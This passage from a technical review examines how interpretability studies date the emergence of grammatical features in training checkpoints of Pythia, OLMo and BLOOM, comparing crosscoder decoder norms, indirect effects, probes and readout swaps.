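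Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that gradient estimates do not guarantee a causal relationship, although theirs agreed well with exact removal of the top latents.

### Relative indirect effects in three models

Bayazit and colleagues apply the method to three models of about a billion parameters. The last checkpoint for each model comes from the end of training.

| Model | Layer | Checkpoints, in training tokens | Agreement tests |
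|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 8 of 16 | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | BLiMP |
| OLMo-1B | 8 of 16 | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3,048 billion | BLiMP |
| BLOOM-1B | 12 of 24 | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | MultiBLiMP, CLAMS |

For each model, they fit crosscoders to neighbouring pairs of checkpoints and to the last three together. Each crosscoder has 16,384 latents and is trained on 400 million tokens. The tests check subject-verb agreement. BLiMP is in English, and the 3,577 examples used here include irregular plurals and sentences with a distracting noun before the verb. MultiBLiMP covers six of BLOOM's languages, and the CLAMS examples are in English and French.

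The Pythia checkpoints correspond to roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. None falls between steps 512 and 2,000, the interval in which Ge and colleagues found that most emergent latents begin to grow. The study can therefore show that a latent's effect grew between two checkpoints, but not exactly when.

To compare checkpoints, the researchers average each latent's estimated effect over examples and set averages below 0.1 to zero. They then compute the relative indirect effect. For checkpoints $a$ and $b$, it is

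$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{\,b}|}{|\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{\,a}| + |\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{\,b}|}$$

They assign a latent to the earlier checkpoint if its score is below 0.3 and to the later one if its score is above 0.7. Otherwise, they call it shared. A score of 0.7 means the latent's effect at the later checkpoint is about 2.3 times its effect at the earlier one.

With three checkpoints, each latent has three scores that add up to 1. The 0.3 and 0.7 cut-offs apply only to pairs, and the researchers give no numerical rule for triplets, so the labels can be hard to reproduce. In the Pythia triplet, latent 10523 has scores of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and they list it as specific to the middle checkpoint. Latent 11987 has nearly the same scores with the last two swapped (0.01, 0.30 and 0.69), but they list it as shared between the last two checkpoints.

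The researchers labelled the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint by reading the text that most activates them, without seeing the relative scores. In Pythia, early latents often respond to word pieces or particular words, while later ones more often respond to grammatical classes.

| Latent | Responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1067 | The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
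| 10523 | Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 6746 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

OLMo shows a similar trend over a longer period. In BLOOM, many early latents are specific to one language, such as one for English main verbs, while later ones more often respond to the same grammatical role in several languages.

The trend has exceptions. Two of Pythia's late latents detect line breaks. One latent, for "man", has an effect at the first and last checkpoints but almost none in between. In BLOOM's English and French test, the researchers could not interpret five of the six latents specific to the final checkpoint. The evidence for a shift towards grammar therefore comes from the latents they could label, and it is stronger for Pythia than for BLOOM.

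The crosscoder also captures less of what the model uses as training goes on. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the triplet crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 at the first checkpoint, 0.16 at the second and 0.54 at the third. Some features that are causally important at the end of training may therefore have no matching latent, so the crosscoder could not date them.

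### Change after accuracy levels off

Pythia-1B's accuracy on BLiMP rises from about 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stays stable. Many of the 100 latents with the largest effects matter at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others matter at only one of these checkpoints. In OLMo, activations keep changing after accuracy has mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens. BLOOM performs about equally well at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but its most important latents overlap more between languages at the later checkpoint. The latents for Hindi and Arabic overlap less with those for the other languages, and much of Hindi's overlap comes from latents for punctuation.

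These changes could partly reflect how the crosscoder divides up the activations. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing Pythia-1B's own neurons and its attention heads, which move information between tokens. Accuracy on agreement across a prepositional phrase is 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. Over the same period, the number of neurons at the subject needed for half the effect falls from about 555 to 31.

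Yao and colleagues score a component in two ways. Let $G$ be the model's log-probability preference for the right verb. Necessity is the share of $G$ that disappears when they replace the component's output with its average:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G}$$

Sufficiency measures how far the preference moves towards the opposite verb when they give the component the output it has for the opposite subject, such as "keys" instead of "key":

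$$\text{Suff} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped output}}}{G - G_{\text{opposite subject}}}$$

The table gives the smaller of the two scores for two heads.

| Step | Head 7 in layer 15 | Head 7 in layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 3.5% or less |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The layer 13 head becomes important at step 5,000 with a 10% cut-off, at step 8,000 with 20% and at step 50,000 with 50%. The layer 15 head meets the 50% cut-off at step 5,000 only, although it carries much of the agreement signal well before and after that. Slowly changing causal effects have the same cut-off problem as slowly changing norms.

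A feature is also distinct from the heads that transmit it. Information about whether the subject is plural can reach the verb through a different head without the network losing or relearning the feature. Both heads come after layer 8, where Bayazit and colleagues fitted their crosscoders, so a plural-noun latent at that layer could keep the same effect even if the head changes.

### What a ratio of effects hides

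The relative indirect effect discards the size and sign of the effects. The examples below are invented.

| Earlier effect | Later effect | Relative indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The first two latents get the same score, even though an effect of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.35 and an effect of 3 multiplies them by about 20. The third latent first favours the wrong answer and later favours the right one. The fourth reverses its role completely but still counts as shared. These two rows assume that the 0.1 floor applies to the size of an effect, regardless of its sign. Read literally, the rule sets every negative effect to zero, which would hide the early effects in favour of the wrong answer and give both latents a score of 1.

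In the last row, the latent's small effect barely changes between checkpoints, but the floor sets only the earlier value to zero, so the latent scores 1 and seems entirely specific to the later checkpoint. Without the floor, it would score 0.55. A score of exactly 1 is therefore weak evidence that the latent had no earlier effect.

Averaging over examples can hide an effect before the ratio is computed. Suppose a latent responds to any plural noun and favours plural verbs. It helps the model predict the verb after "The teachers near the desk" but hurts its prediction after "The teacher near the desks". If these effects are 1 and −1 and the two types of sentence are equally common, the average is zero and the latent gets no causal date. Reporting the signed effect for each type of sentence at every checkpoint would avoid this.

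### Agreement across a prepositional phrase

Ge and colleagues follow effects through all 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, using their 98,304-latent crosscoder at layer 6. One task uses sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which a prepositional phrase separates the subject from its verb. They measure the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. Instead of setting a code to zero, they replace it with its value on a counterpart sentence with singular and plural swapped:

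$$\text{attribution}_i^t = \big(z_i(x) - z_i(\tilde x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m^t}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the counterpart and $m$ is the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's, so a positive attribution means the latent helps the model choose the right verb. In practice, they average the gradient over ten points, as before.

The most important latents emerge in an order that fits the task. Latents 18341 and 47045 come first and respond to plural nouns, with 47045 responding more specifically to plural subjects. Latent 68813 comes next and marks compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk". Latents 50159 and 69636 come last and respond to the ends of those phrases, where the model has to predict the verb. Latent 69636 identifies the endings more accurately than 50159.

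Latents 68813, 50159 and 69636 each have the largest attribution at different points as training continues. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the network replacing parts of its mechanism while still performing the same task. A latent that no longer ranks first may still help, so a rule based on rank could record a decline only because another latent has become more useful.

The researchers then tested whether the high-scoring latents are enough to explain performance. For each task, they ranked latents by average attribution over all checkpoints, using 1,000 examples. On agreement, removing a few tens of the top latents disrupted performance, while keeping only those latents largely restored it. Random sets of the same size had far less effect. Crosscoders for two other training runs of Pythia-160M and for a GPT-2 model also yielded small sets of latents with significant effects on agreement.

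These tests are stronger evidence for the set as a whole than for the date assigned to any one latent. Ranking by average attribution also favours latents that matter for a long time. A latent with an attribution of 1 at three checkpoints and zero at the other 29 averages 0.09, so it ranks below one with a constant attribution of 0.2.

The method worked less well for indirect-object identification, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top latents greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those latents did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the top latents distinguish the two names, but that the rest of the task requires many other features. This result, reported in the appendix, is an exception to their statement in the main text that tens of latents could disrupt or recover performance on all tasks.

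### What else changes a causal date

The choice of task can change when a latent seems most important. In the BLOOM triplet crosscoder of Bayazit and colleagues, latent 5819 responds to the start of a new clause after punctuation. Its relative effects at the three checkpoints are 0.49, 0.37 and 0.15 on English examples from MultiBLiMP, and 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42 on French examples. The largest effect is therefore at the first checkpoint for English and the last for French, although the latent and its decoder vectors are the same in both tests. A latent with an effect close to zero on an agreement task may still matter for other tasks.

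When a latent begins to affect the outputs also depends on how the effect is measured. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also studies agreement in Pythia, but measures the difference between probabilities instead of log-probabilities. Suppose that "are" and "is" each have a probability of 0.001 without a latent, and that the latent raises "are" to 0.002. At a later checkpoint, each has a probability of 0.1 without the latent, which raises "are" to 0.2. The latent's effect on the log-probability difference is 0.69 at both checkpoints, but its effect on the probability difference grows from 0.001 to 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.05, the latent passes at both checkpoints if the measure uses log-probabilities, but only at the later one if it uses probabilities.

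Yao and colleagues divide the effect by the model's total preference for the right answer, but this ratio is unstable when the total preference is small. If the total preference is only 0.02 early in training, a change of 0.01 counts as 50%. For this reason, they leave the earliest checkpoints out of their table of head scores.

The replacement value determines which part of a latent's contribution the test removes. Suppose a latent responds to nouns for people and has a code of 4 on both "teacher" and "teachers". Setting its code to zero may change the verb prediction, but replacing it with the code from the counterpart sentence changes nothing. If a latent is active only on plural nouns, both replacements set its code to zero when the subject is plural. When the subject is singular, the code is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, while using the counterpart's code switches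 the latent on.

Replacing a code with its average over the task is another option. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the code, the first-order effect of setting the code to zero depends on

$$\mathbb{E}[z\,g] = \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \text{Cov}(z, g)$$

Replacing the code with its average leaves only the covariance in the estimated effect, which reflects how the code varies between examples. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the covariance with the part of the effect that comes from the latent's average level, in four language models. The covariance was larger in 17% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. In most of the other cases, the average level contributed more, and replacing the code with its average would not remove that contribution.

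An estimate designed for one replacement can poorly predict the effect of another. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this for connections in a model of the fly's visual system. When the intervention used average values, first-order estimates designed for that replacement had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the true effects, while estimates designed for replacement with zero had a correlation of only 0.13. Language models may behave differently, but effects measured with different replacements shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

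An important feature can seem unnecessary when other latents carry the same information. Suppose removing a plural latent has an effect of 2 at step 5,000, and by step 50,000 a second latent carries the same information. Removing the first latent may then have no effect, even if its code, decoder vector and normal contribution have not changed. Removing the latents separately and then together would reveal the overlap. If removing either one alone has no effect but removing both has an effect of 2, the network still uses the information, so the fall in the first latent's effect should not count as the feature's disappearance.

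## Can a feature be present before the outputs show it?

Every indirect effect passes through the readout, the model's final matrix, which changes during training like the rest of the network. The hidden states might therefore separate singular from plural subjects before the readout turns that difference into a higher score for "are". A causal test would then date the plural feature's appearance too late.

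The readout changes quickly early in training. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of OLMo-1B with separate matrices for input and output tokens. By step 20,000, the average cosine similarity between a token's readout row and its starting value was about 0.56, compared with 0.87 for input vectors. Rows also settle at different times. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) found that the vectors for frequent words such as "the" reach their final values sooner than those for rare words. A feature that mainly affects rare words may therefore take longer to show in the outputs.

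### Three sources of change in a score

A token's score is the dot product of the last hidden state $h$ and the token's readout row $w_v$. Let $\Delta h$ and $\Delta w_v$ be the changes in each between an earlier checkpoint $a$ and a later checkpoint $b$. He and colleagues split the change in the score into three terms:

$$\Delta s_v = \underbrace{\Delta h \cdot w_v^a}_{\text{hidden state}} + \underbrace{h^a \cdot \Delta w_v}_{\text{readout}} + \underbrace{\Delta h \cdot \Delta w_v}_{\text{both together}}$$

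The same split applies to the difference between two tokens' scores. In this invented example, the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" has two coordinates, and the second represents the plural subject.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Readout row for "are" minus row for "is" | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Score for "are" minus score for "is" | −1 | 4 |

The score difference rises by 5, the sum of a hidden-state term of −1, a readout term of 5 and a joint term of 1. The plural coordinate is 2 at both checkpoints, so the model's switch from "is" to "are" marks when the readout changed.

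He et al. show a real case with the same phrase. They score Pythia-1B's hidden state at step 1,000 with the readout from that step and the readout from the end of training. The step-1,000 readout favours "is", while the final readout favours "are". The hidden state is the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the readout term.

### Decodable but not expressed

He and colleagues look for such gaps more widely by comparing three measurements of the same hidden states. Availability is the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell singular from plural subjects. Native expression is how often the model's own readout scores the right verb above the wrong one. The third is the accuracy of the best readout from any other checkpoint except the final one.

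A probe can succeed where the model fails because the probe learns its direction from labelled examples, while the model can use only the difference between its readout rows for the two answers. In the invented example, a probe could read the plural coordinate at the earlier checkpoint, but the model's readout gives that coordinate zero weight.

The simplest test has 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", made by combining the singular and plural forms of 20 nouns with eight phrases. The probe is always tested on nouns that were not in its training data. The table also includes sentences with more varied nouns and verbs, sentences with a relative clause ("The teacher that likes the students"), and a choice between "herself" and "himself".

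| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own answers, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Own answers, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, varied agreement | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 100% | 90% |
| Pythia-6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 85% | 90% |
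| Pythia-1B, simple agreement | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 100% | 55% |

At step 512, the probe can identify the subject's number almost perfectly in every agreement test, while the model's own answers are at chance or worse. This gap does not always occur. For "herself" and "himself", probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers rise together.

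It is uncertain how long the feature is present before the outputs show it, because Pythia-6.9B's answers on simple and varied agreement have already improved by step 1,000, and Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

It is also unclear how much of the gap at step 512 comes from the readout. If only the readout were late, a somewhat later one should have extracted the subject's number from the step-512 hidden states, but none of the intermediate readouts did better than chance on simple agreement. The hidden states may also have had to change, moving the information into a direction that some readout would use.

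### What the probe controls rule out

A probe might succeed by using something other than a learned feature. He et al. therefore train probes on the prompt's words alone, and on random numbers in place of hidden states. Both kinds of probe score near chance on simple agreement. With shuffled labels, accuracy stays below 56% on the agreement tests.

Testing the probe at step 0 is the most important control for dating when a feature appears, because it shows what can already be decoded from a network with random weights. On indirect-object identification, the probe scores 92.8% at step 0 in Pythia-6.9B, so the early gap between the probe and the outputs on this task is not evidence that the model had learned something it could not yet express. On three number-comparison tasks, the probe starts at 86–89%, probably because it learns a value for each number from the number's token.

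Some gaps between what a probe finds and what the outputs show last until the end of training. On the relative-clause test, the fully trained Pythia-6.9B prefers the right verb in 75% of cases, while the probe scores 100% and the best intermediate readout 79%. The 75% overstates how often the model would write the right verb, because that verb is never its top prediction among all tokens. An output test that requires the top prediction would therefore find that this ability never appears.

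### Swapping readouts between checkpoints

Scoring fixed hidden states with another checkpoint's readout isolates the readout term, but the result can depend on the two readouts' coordinates. If every hidden state and every readout row rotated in the same way, all the scores would stay the same. Applying the rotated readout to the unrotated hidden states would change the scores, even though the model's abilities had not changed.

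On all 320 simple agreement prompts, Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden states give 80.0% accuracy with their own readout and 92.5% with the final one. He and colleagues then use Procrustes alignment to rotate the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. Accuracy falls to 56.6%, below the 80.0% from the step-1,000 readout, so the gain depends on how the final readout is oriented. The final readout may have acquired that orientation through training, so the drop does not prove that the gain is an artefact. But it does make the gain weak evidence that the step-1,000 readout was limiting the model's accuracy.

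Swapping readouts between checkpoints gives firmer evidence for next-token prediction in general. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowers the loss of Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 4.5. For step-512 states, the loss falls by 0.15 nats, which raises that probability by about 16%. On the part of the text where He and colleagues tested alignment, the alignment did not change which readout was best for these early states.

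Most of that gain comes from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data. English makes up only 2.3% of the test tokens but about 97% of the training text. For English, the best swap lowers the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and applying the step-1,000 readout to the step-256 states raises the loss by 0.73 nats. A lag measured on the mixed text would therefore be a poor guide to how late an English grammar feature is expressed.

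A faulty readout can also make a feature seem to disappear. He and colleagues scored Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 47,000 with readouts from later checkpoints. The loss was 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000 and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The hidden states were the same each time, so the spike comes from the step-116,000 readout. Causal tests could therefore show features as lost at that checkpoint and recovered later.

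### Changing how fast the readout learns

Swapping readouts shows what a different one would do with existing hidden states. To test whether the readout's learning affects the timing, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Three of the models started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, differing only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal rate.

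| Readout learning rate | Median peak of readout latents | Probe's lead gone by | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | Step 128 | Step 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Normal | Step 64 | Step 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4 times | Step 32 | Step 1,024 | 3.369 |

The peaks are in the decoder norms of dictionaries fitted to each model's readout, and they were the same in all three fits per model. A fourth model, with half the usual warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises), had the same median peak as the normal model. Its final loss was 3.350, so all four final losses are within 0.06 nats of each other.

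The probe's lead at steps 256 and 512 was largest in the model with the slowest readout and smallest in the one with the fastest. Swapping readouts between checkpoints gave the same ordering. In the slow-readout model, applying the step-512 readout to step-256 states lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and the gain remained after alignment. In the fast-readout model, each checkpoint's own readout gave the lowest loss. With the normal learning rate, swaps lowered the loss by at most 0.05 nats, so the readout hardly lagged by this measure.

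The differences in loss were much larger early in training than at the end. At step 128, the fast-readout model's loss was 2.08 nats lower than the slow one's. Someone studying early checkpoints could conclude that one model had learned much more than the other, when much of the difference came from how soon each model's outputs could reflect what it had learned.

This is the best evidence that the readout's learning rate affects when information reaches the outputs, but it comes from one small setting with a single training run per condition. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models and about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may differ in larger models. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the hidden states, because the training signal reaches them through the readout.

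The probe in this experiment predicted which of four frequency classes, from common to rare, the next token belonged to, rather than a grammatical feature. From step 2,048 onwards, every model's own predictions were better than the probe's, so a model can use information that a linear probe misses. The evidence about agreement comes from the larger Pythia models and covers only choices between two given answers. Neither experiment shows when a model could first use a feature in open-ended writing.

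### What a causal birth date marks

Other studies have found information in a network before its outputs show it. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that, on all eight of its tasks, a probe could extract the right output at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) found that ordinary prompts failed to produce the desired output at some intermediate checkpoints, but worked when the module that encodes the prompt was replaced with its final version. This is stronger evidence than a probe, because the rest of the intermediate model produced the output itself.

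A model may also represent a feature at the end of pretraining without using it in its outputs. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that probes could classify negated statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model tested, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Further training as an assistant corrected the answers. A causal test comparing the base and assistant versions might date the truth feature to the assistant training, although the base model already represented it.

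Decodable information may also go unused. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on six Pythia models at eight checkpoints, starting at step 1,000, and the probes were nearly perfect from the first checkpoint. Xun then pushed the activations along each probe's direction to test whether this changed the answer. The push had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and in four of the other five it shifted the model toward the wrong answer. This does not prove that the information was unused, because the network might use it along a different direction. The study also has no probe at step 0, so it cannot show whether training created the information. It does show that a model need not use a direction that works well for a probe. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes the related point that a high decoding score does not show how much the information shapes the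 representation.

In the invented example, removing the plural part of the hidden state, (0, 2), does not change the score difference under the earlier readout but lowers it by 4 under the later one. The plural part is the same in both cases, so its decoder norm, firing rate and reconstruction contribution could all stay constant while its indirect effect grows from 0 to 4. The date assigned to the feature can therefore depend on which of these is measured.

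A causal birth date is when the network first uses a feature in a way that affects the chosen output. It is the right date for a claim about behaviour, but the network may have begun to represent the feature earlier. A probe's date is when a classifier can first decode the information, which may be long before the network uses it, or at step 0 if random weights are enough. He and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own answers, a probe with its step-0 baseline, and the results of swapping readouts. If the probe improves first and a readout from later in training can already extract the answer, the delay is at least partly in the readout. If no readout can extract it, as with agreement at step 512, the hidden states may still have to change before the model can express what the probe finds.

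## Do the four tests give the same date?

Decoder norm, firing rate, reconstruction contribution and indirect effect can each give a different date, even when all four are computed correctly. They disagree partly because they measure different things and partly because of where the cut-offs are set. A hypothetical latent shows how much each cause can matter.

### One latent under every test

Suppose a crosscoder has a latent for irregular plurals such as "octopi". In every million tokens, its code is 4 on 10 tokens, 1 on another 100 and 0 on the rest. The latent fires on a token when its code times its decoder norm exceeds 0.5. The table gives invented measurements at eight checkpoints. The scaling ratio, used here in place of the reconstruction contribution, measures how much of the latent's step-8,000 contribution the activations contain at each checkpoint. The indirect effect is the change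 in the model's preference for "have" over "has".

| Step | Decoder norm | Firings per million tokens | Scaling ratio | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.55 | 110 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 110 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 110 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 16,000 | 0.90 | 110 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
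| 143,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The firing rates follow from the norms. At step 512, the largest contribution is 4 × 0.12 = 0.48, just below the threshold, so the latent never fires. At step 1,000 it fires on the 10 tokens with a code of 4, and from step 2,000 on all 110 tokens. By step 143,000 the norm has fallen enough that the latent again fires only on those 10 tokens.

| Test | Cut-off | Birth date | Present at step 143,000? |
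|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling ratio | 0.2 | Step 512 | Yes |
| Any firing | Above zero | Step 1,000 | Yes |
| Decoder norm | 0.3 | Step 1,000 | No |
| Firing rate | Half its peak | Step 2,000 | No |
| Indirect effect | 0.1 | Step 4,000 | No |

The latest birth date is about eight times the earliest. The tests also give different answers about whether the finished network has the feature. Stecher and colleagues' rule requires a latent to fire on 0.5% of tokens. This latent never gets a birth date under that rule, because it fires on only 0.011% of tokens at its peak.

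Much of the spread in dates comes from the cut-offs. If every quantity has to reach half of its own peak, the norm, the firing rate and the scaling ratio all give step 2,000, and only the indirect effect gives a later date, step 8,000. That gap remains because the later layers change. Between steps 2,000 and 8,000, the norm less than doubles while the effect grows about 13-fold with the same codes, so the later layers have become about seven times as sensitive to the latent.

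Other cut-offs reverse the order. With 0.1 for the norm, 0.01 for the effect and 0.5 for the scaling ratio, the birth dates are steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the scaling ratio gives the latest date instead of the earliest. Neither set of cut-offs is unreasonable. A scaling ratio of 0.2 corresponds to only 4% of the saving in reconstruction error at step 8,000, and a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to 25%.

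Two measurements can also rise and fall together but give different dates. Across the eight checkpoints, the norm has a correlation of 0.98 with the scaling ratio and 0.84 with the indirect effect. But with the cut-offs in the table, the norm and the scaling ratio give different birth dates and different results at the end of training, and the indirect effect gives a birth date four times as late as the norm's. Most published comparisons between tests are correlations, so they don't rule out such differences.

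### Which orderings are forced?

How the tests work partly determines the order of their dates. In a gated crosscoder, a latent fires on a token only if its norm exceeds the threshold divided by its code. The invented latent therefore starts firing once its norm passes 0.5/4 = 0.125 and reaches its full rate once the norm passes 0.5. A norm cut-off of 0.3 lies between these values. Whatever shape the norm curve takes, this latent can't pass the norm test before it first fires, and it can't reach half its peak rate before it passes the norm test.

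The order changes for a latent with smaller codes. If the codes were 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 4 and 1, the norm would have to pass 1.25 before the latent fired at all, so the norm test would give the earlier date. Whether the norm test or the firing-rate test gives the earlier date depends on the latent's codes and threshold.

Removing a latent that does not fire on any test prompt changes neither the reconstruction nor the output on those prompts. Removal therefore can't have an effect until the latent fires on at least one of them, which is why the invented effect is exactly zero at steps 256 and 512. This holds only when both tests use the same text and a single firing is enough to pass the firing test. A latent that fires once per million tokens of ordinary text may fire on every prompt in an agreement test, and so pass an effect cut-off without ever meeting a minimum firing rate.

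The scaling ratio usually passes its threshold before the norm does, because the sparsity penalty shortens weak decoder vectors. This order can reverse if the feature's direction rotates during training. The norm can then be large at step 1,000 while the activations contain almost nothing along the step-8,000 direction that the scaling ratio uses.

The norm also usually passes its cut-off before the effect does. Later layers can only learn to use information that is already in the activations, which favours this order. Still, a latent with a norm of 0.1 can have a large effect if the later layers are very sensitive to its direction, so it may pass an effect cut-off while still failing a norm cut-off of 0.3.

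In principle, the best possible linear probe on the last hidden state is at least as accurate as the model's own choice between "are" and "is" on the same prompts, because that choice is itself a linear classifier of that state. A probe trained on a limited number of examples can be less accurate than the best possible one. The argument also fails at earlier layers, since later layers can extract information that no linear probe could find there.

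### The decoder norm and a probe

Ge and colleagues used linear probes to check whether the decoder norm tracks the strength of a feature. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a probe on 100 million tokens to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent was active. If the norm tracks the feature's strength, the probe should make smaller errors at checkpoints where the norm is larger. In a crosscoder with 6,144 latents for Pythia-160M, the correlation between error and norm averaged −0.867 across latents, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

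The average correlation of −0.867 is strong, but the norm works better for some latents than for others. The standard deviation is 0.153, and no correlation can be more than 0.133 below the average because the minimum is −1. Some latents must therefore have correlations considerably weaker than the average.

The classifier's labels come from the crosscoder's shared code, which pools activations across checkpoints, so a token has the same label at step 0 as at step 143,000. The classifier tests how well one checkpoint's activations can reproduce that code, and its errors are comparable across checkpoints because the labels are fixed. Using these labels also builds in some agreement between classifier error and decoder vector length, because a checkpoint that contributes much of the code should predict it well and is likely to have a long decoder vector.

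The check could still have revealed errors in the norm. If the penalty had wrongly shrunk a decoder vector to zero while the activations contained the feature, the probe would have succeeded at a checkpoint where the norm was zero, weakening the correlation. The strong average correlation suggests such cases are not typical of this crosscoder, which avoids the L1 penalty. But the check can't detect a feature that has no latent, or show that a latent represents only one feature.

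The check also doesn't support any particular cut-off, because rescaling a latent's norms leaves the correlation unchanged. It used the smallest dictionary that Ge and colleagues fitted for this model, while their lifetime figures come from one with 16 times as many latents.

### The decoder norm and the indirect effect

Bayazit and colleagues compared the norm with the indirect effect on the same latents. For each of four types of agreement sentence, they took the ten latents with the largest estimated effects and removed them one at a time at two checkpoints. They divided the resulting change in the model's preference at the later checkpoint by the change at the earlier one. A high ratio means the latent matters more at the later checkpoint.

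A good score for assigning latents to checkpoints should rank the latents in the same order as the removal ratio does. The researchers tested two scores, the relative norm and the relative indirect effect. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the removal ratio, averaged over the four sentence types.

| Checkpoints compared | Relative norm | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, steps 64 and 512 | 0.710 | 0.957 |
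| Pythia-1B, steps 512 and 2,000 | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia-1B, steps 2,000 and 143,000 | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| Pythia-1B, overall | 0.787 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-1B, 2 and 4 billion tokens | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo-1B, 4 and 33 billion tokens | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo-1B, 33 and 3,048 billion tokens | 0.797 | 0.932 |
| OLMo-1B, overall as printed | 0.843 | 0.952 |

The printed overall figures for OLMo do not match the rows above them, which average 0.888 for the norm and 0.939 for the effect. If the rows are right, the effect's overall figure in OLMo is about 0.05 higher than the norm's, instead of 0.11 higher. The gap in Pythia is 0.16.

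The relative effect has the higher correlation in 20 of the 24 combinations of sentence type and checkpoint pair. Three of the four exceptions come from OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens, where the norm also does better on average. The norm's lowest correlation, 0.316, is for Pythia at steps 64 and 512, on sentences such as "The granddaughters of every customer don't". With ten latents, unrelated rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so this result is compatible with no relationship. Because the groups are so small, a difference such as 0.941 against 0.915 is also weak evidence for either measure.

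The comparison favours the effect because the relative effect estimates the same quantity that the removal test measures, on the same task. If $R$ is the ratio of a latent's effects at the two checkpoints, its relative effect is $R/(1+R)$, which ranks latents in the same order as $R$, so exact estimates would give a correlation of 1. The correlation of 0.945 therefore confirms that the gradient estimates are accurate, but it does not establish that the effect is a better sign of whether the network has a feature.

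The choice of latents helps too. Every latent in the test has a large estimated effect, so the relative effect is seldom a ratio of two tiny, noisy numbers. The comparison excludes latents that have long decoder vectors but no influence on agreement. Choosing the latents with the largest norms, or a random sample, would give a fairer test.

The norm's lower scores are still informative. Because the code is shared, it roughly cancels when the effects at two checkpoints $a$ and $b$ are divided:

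$$\frac{\text{IE}_i^{\,b}}{\text{IE}_i^{\,a}} \approx \frac{\|d_i^b\|}{\|d_i^a\|} \cdot \frac{g_i^b}{g_i^a}$$

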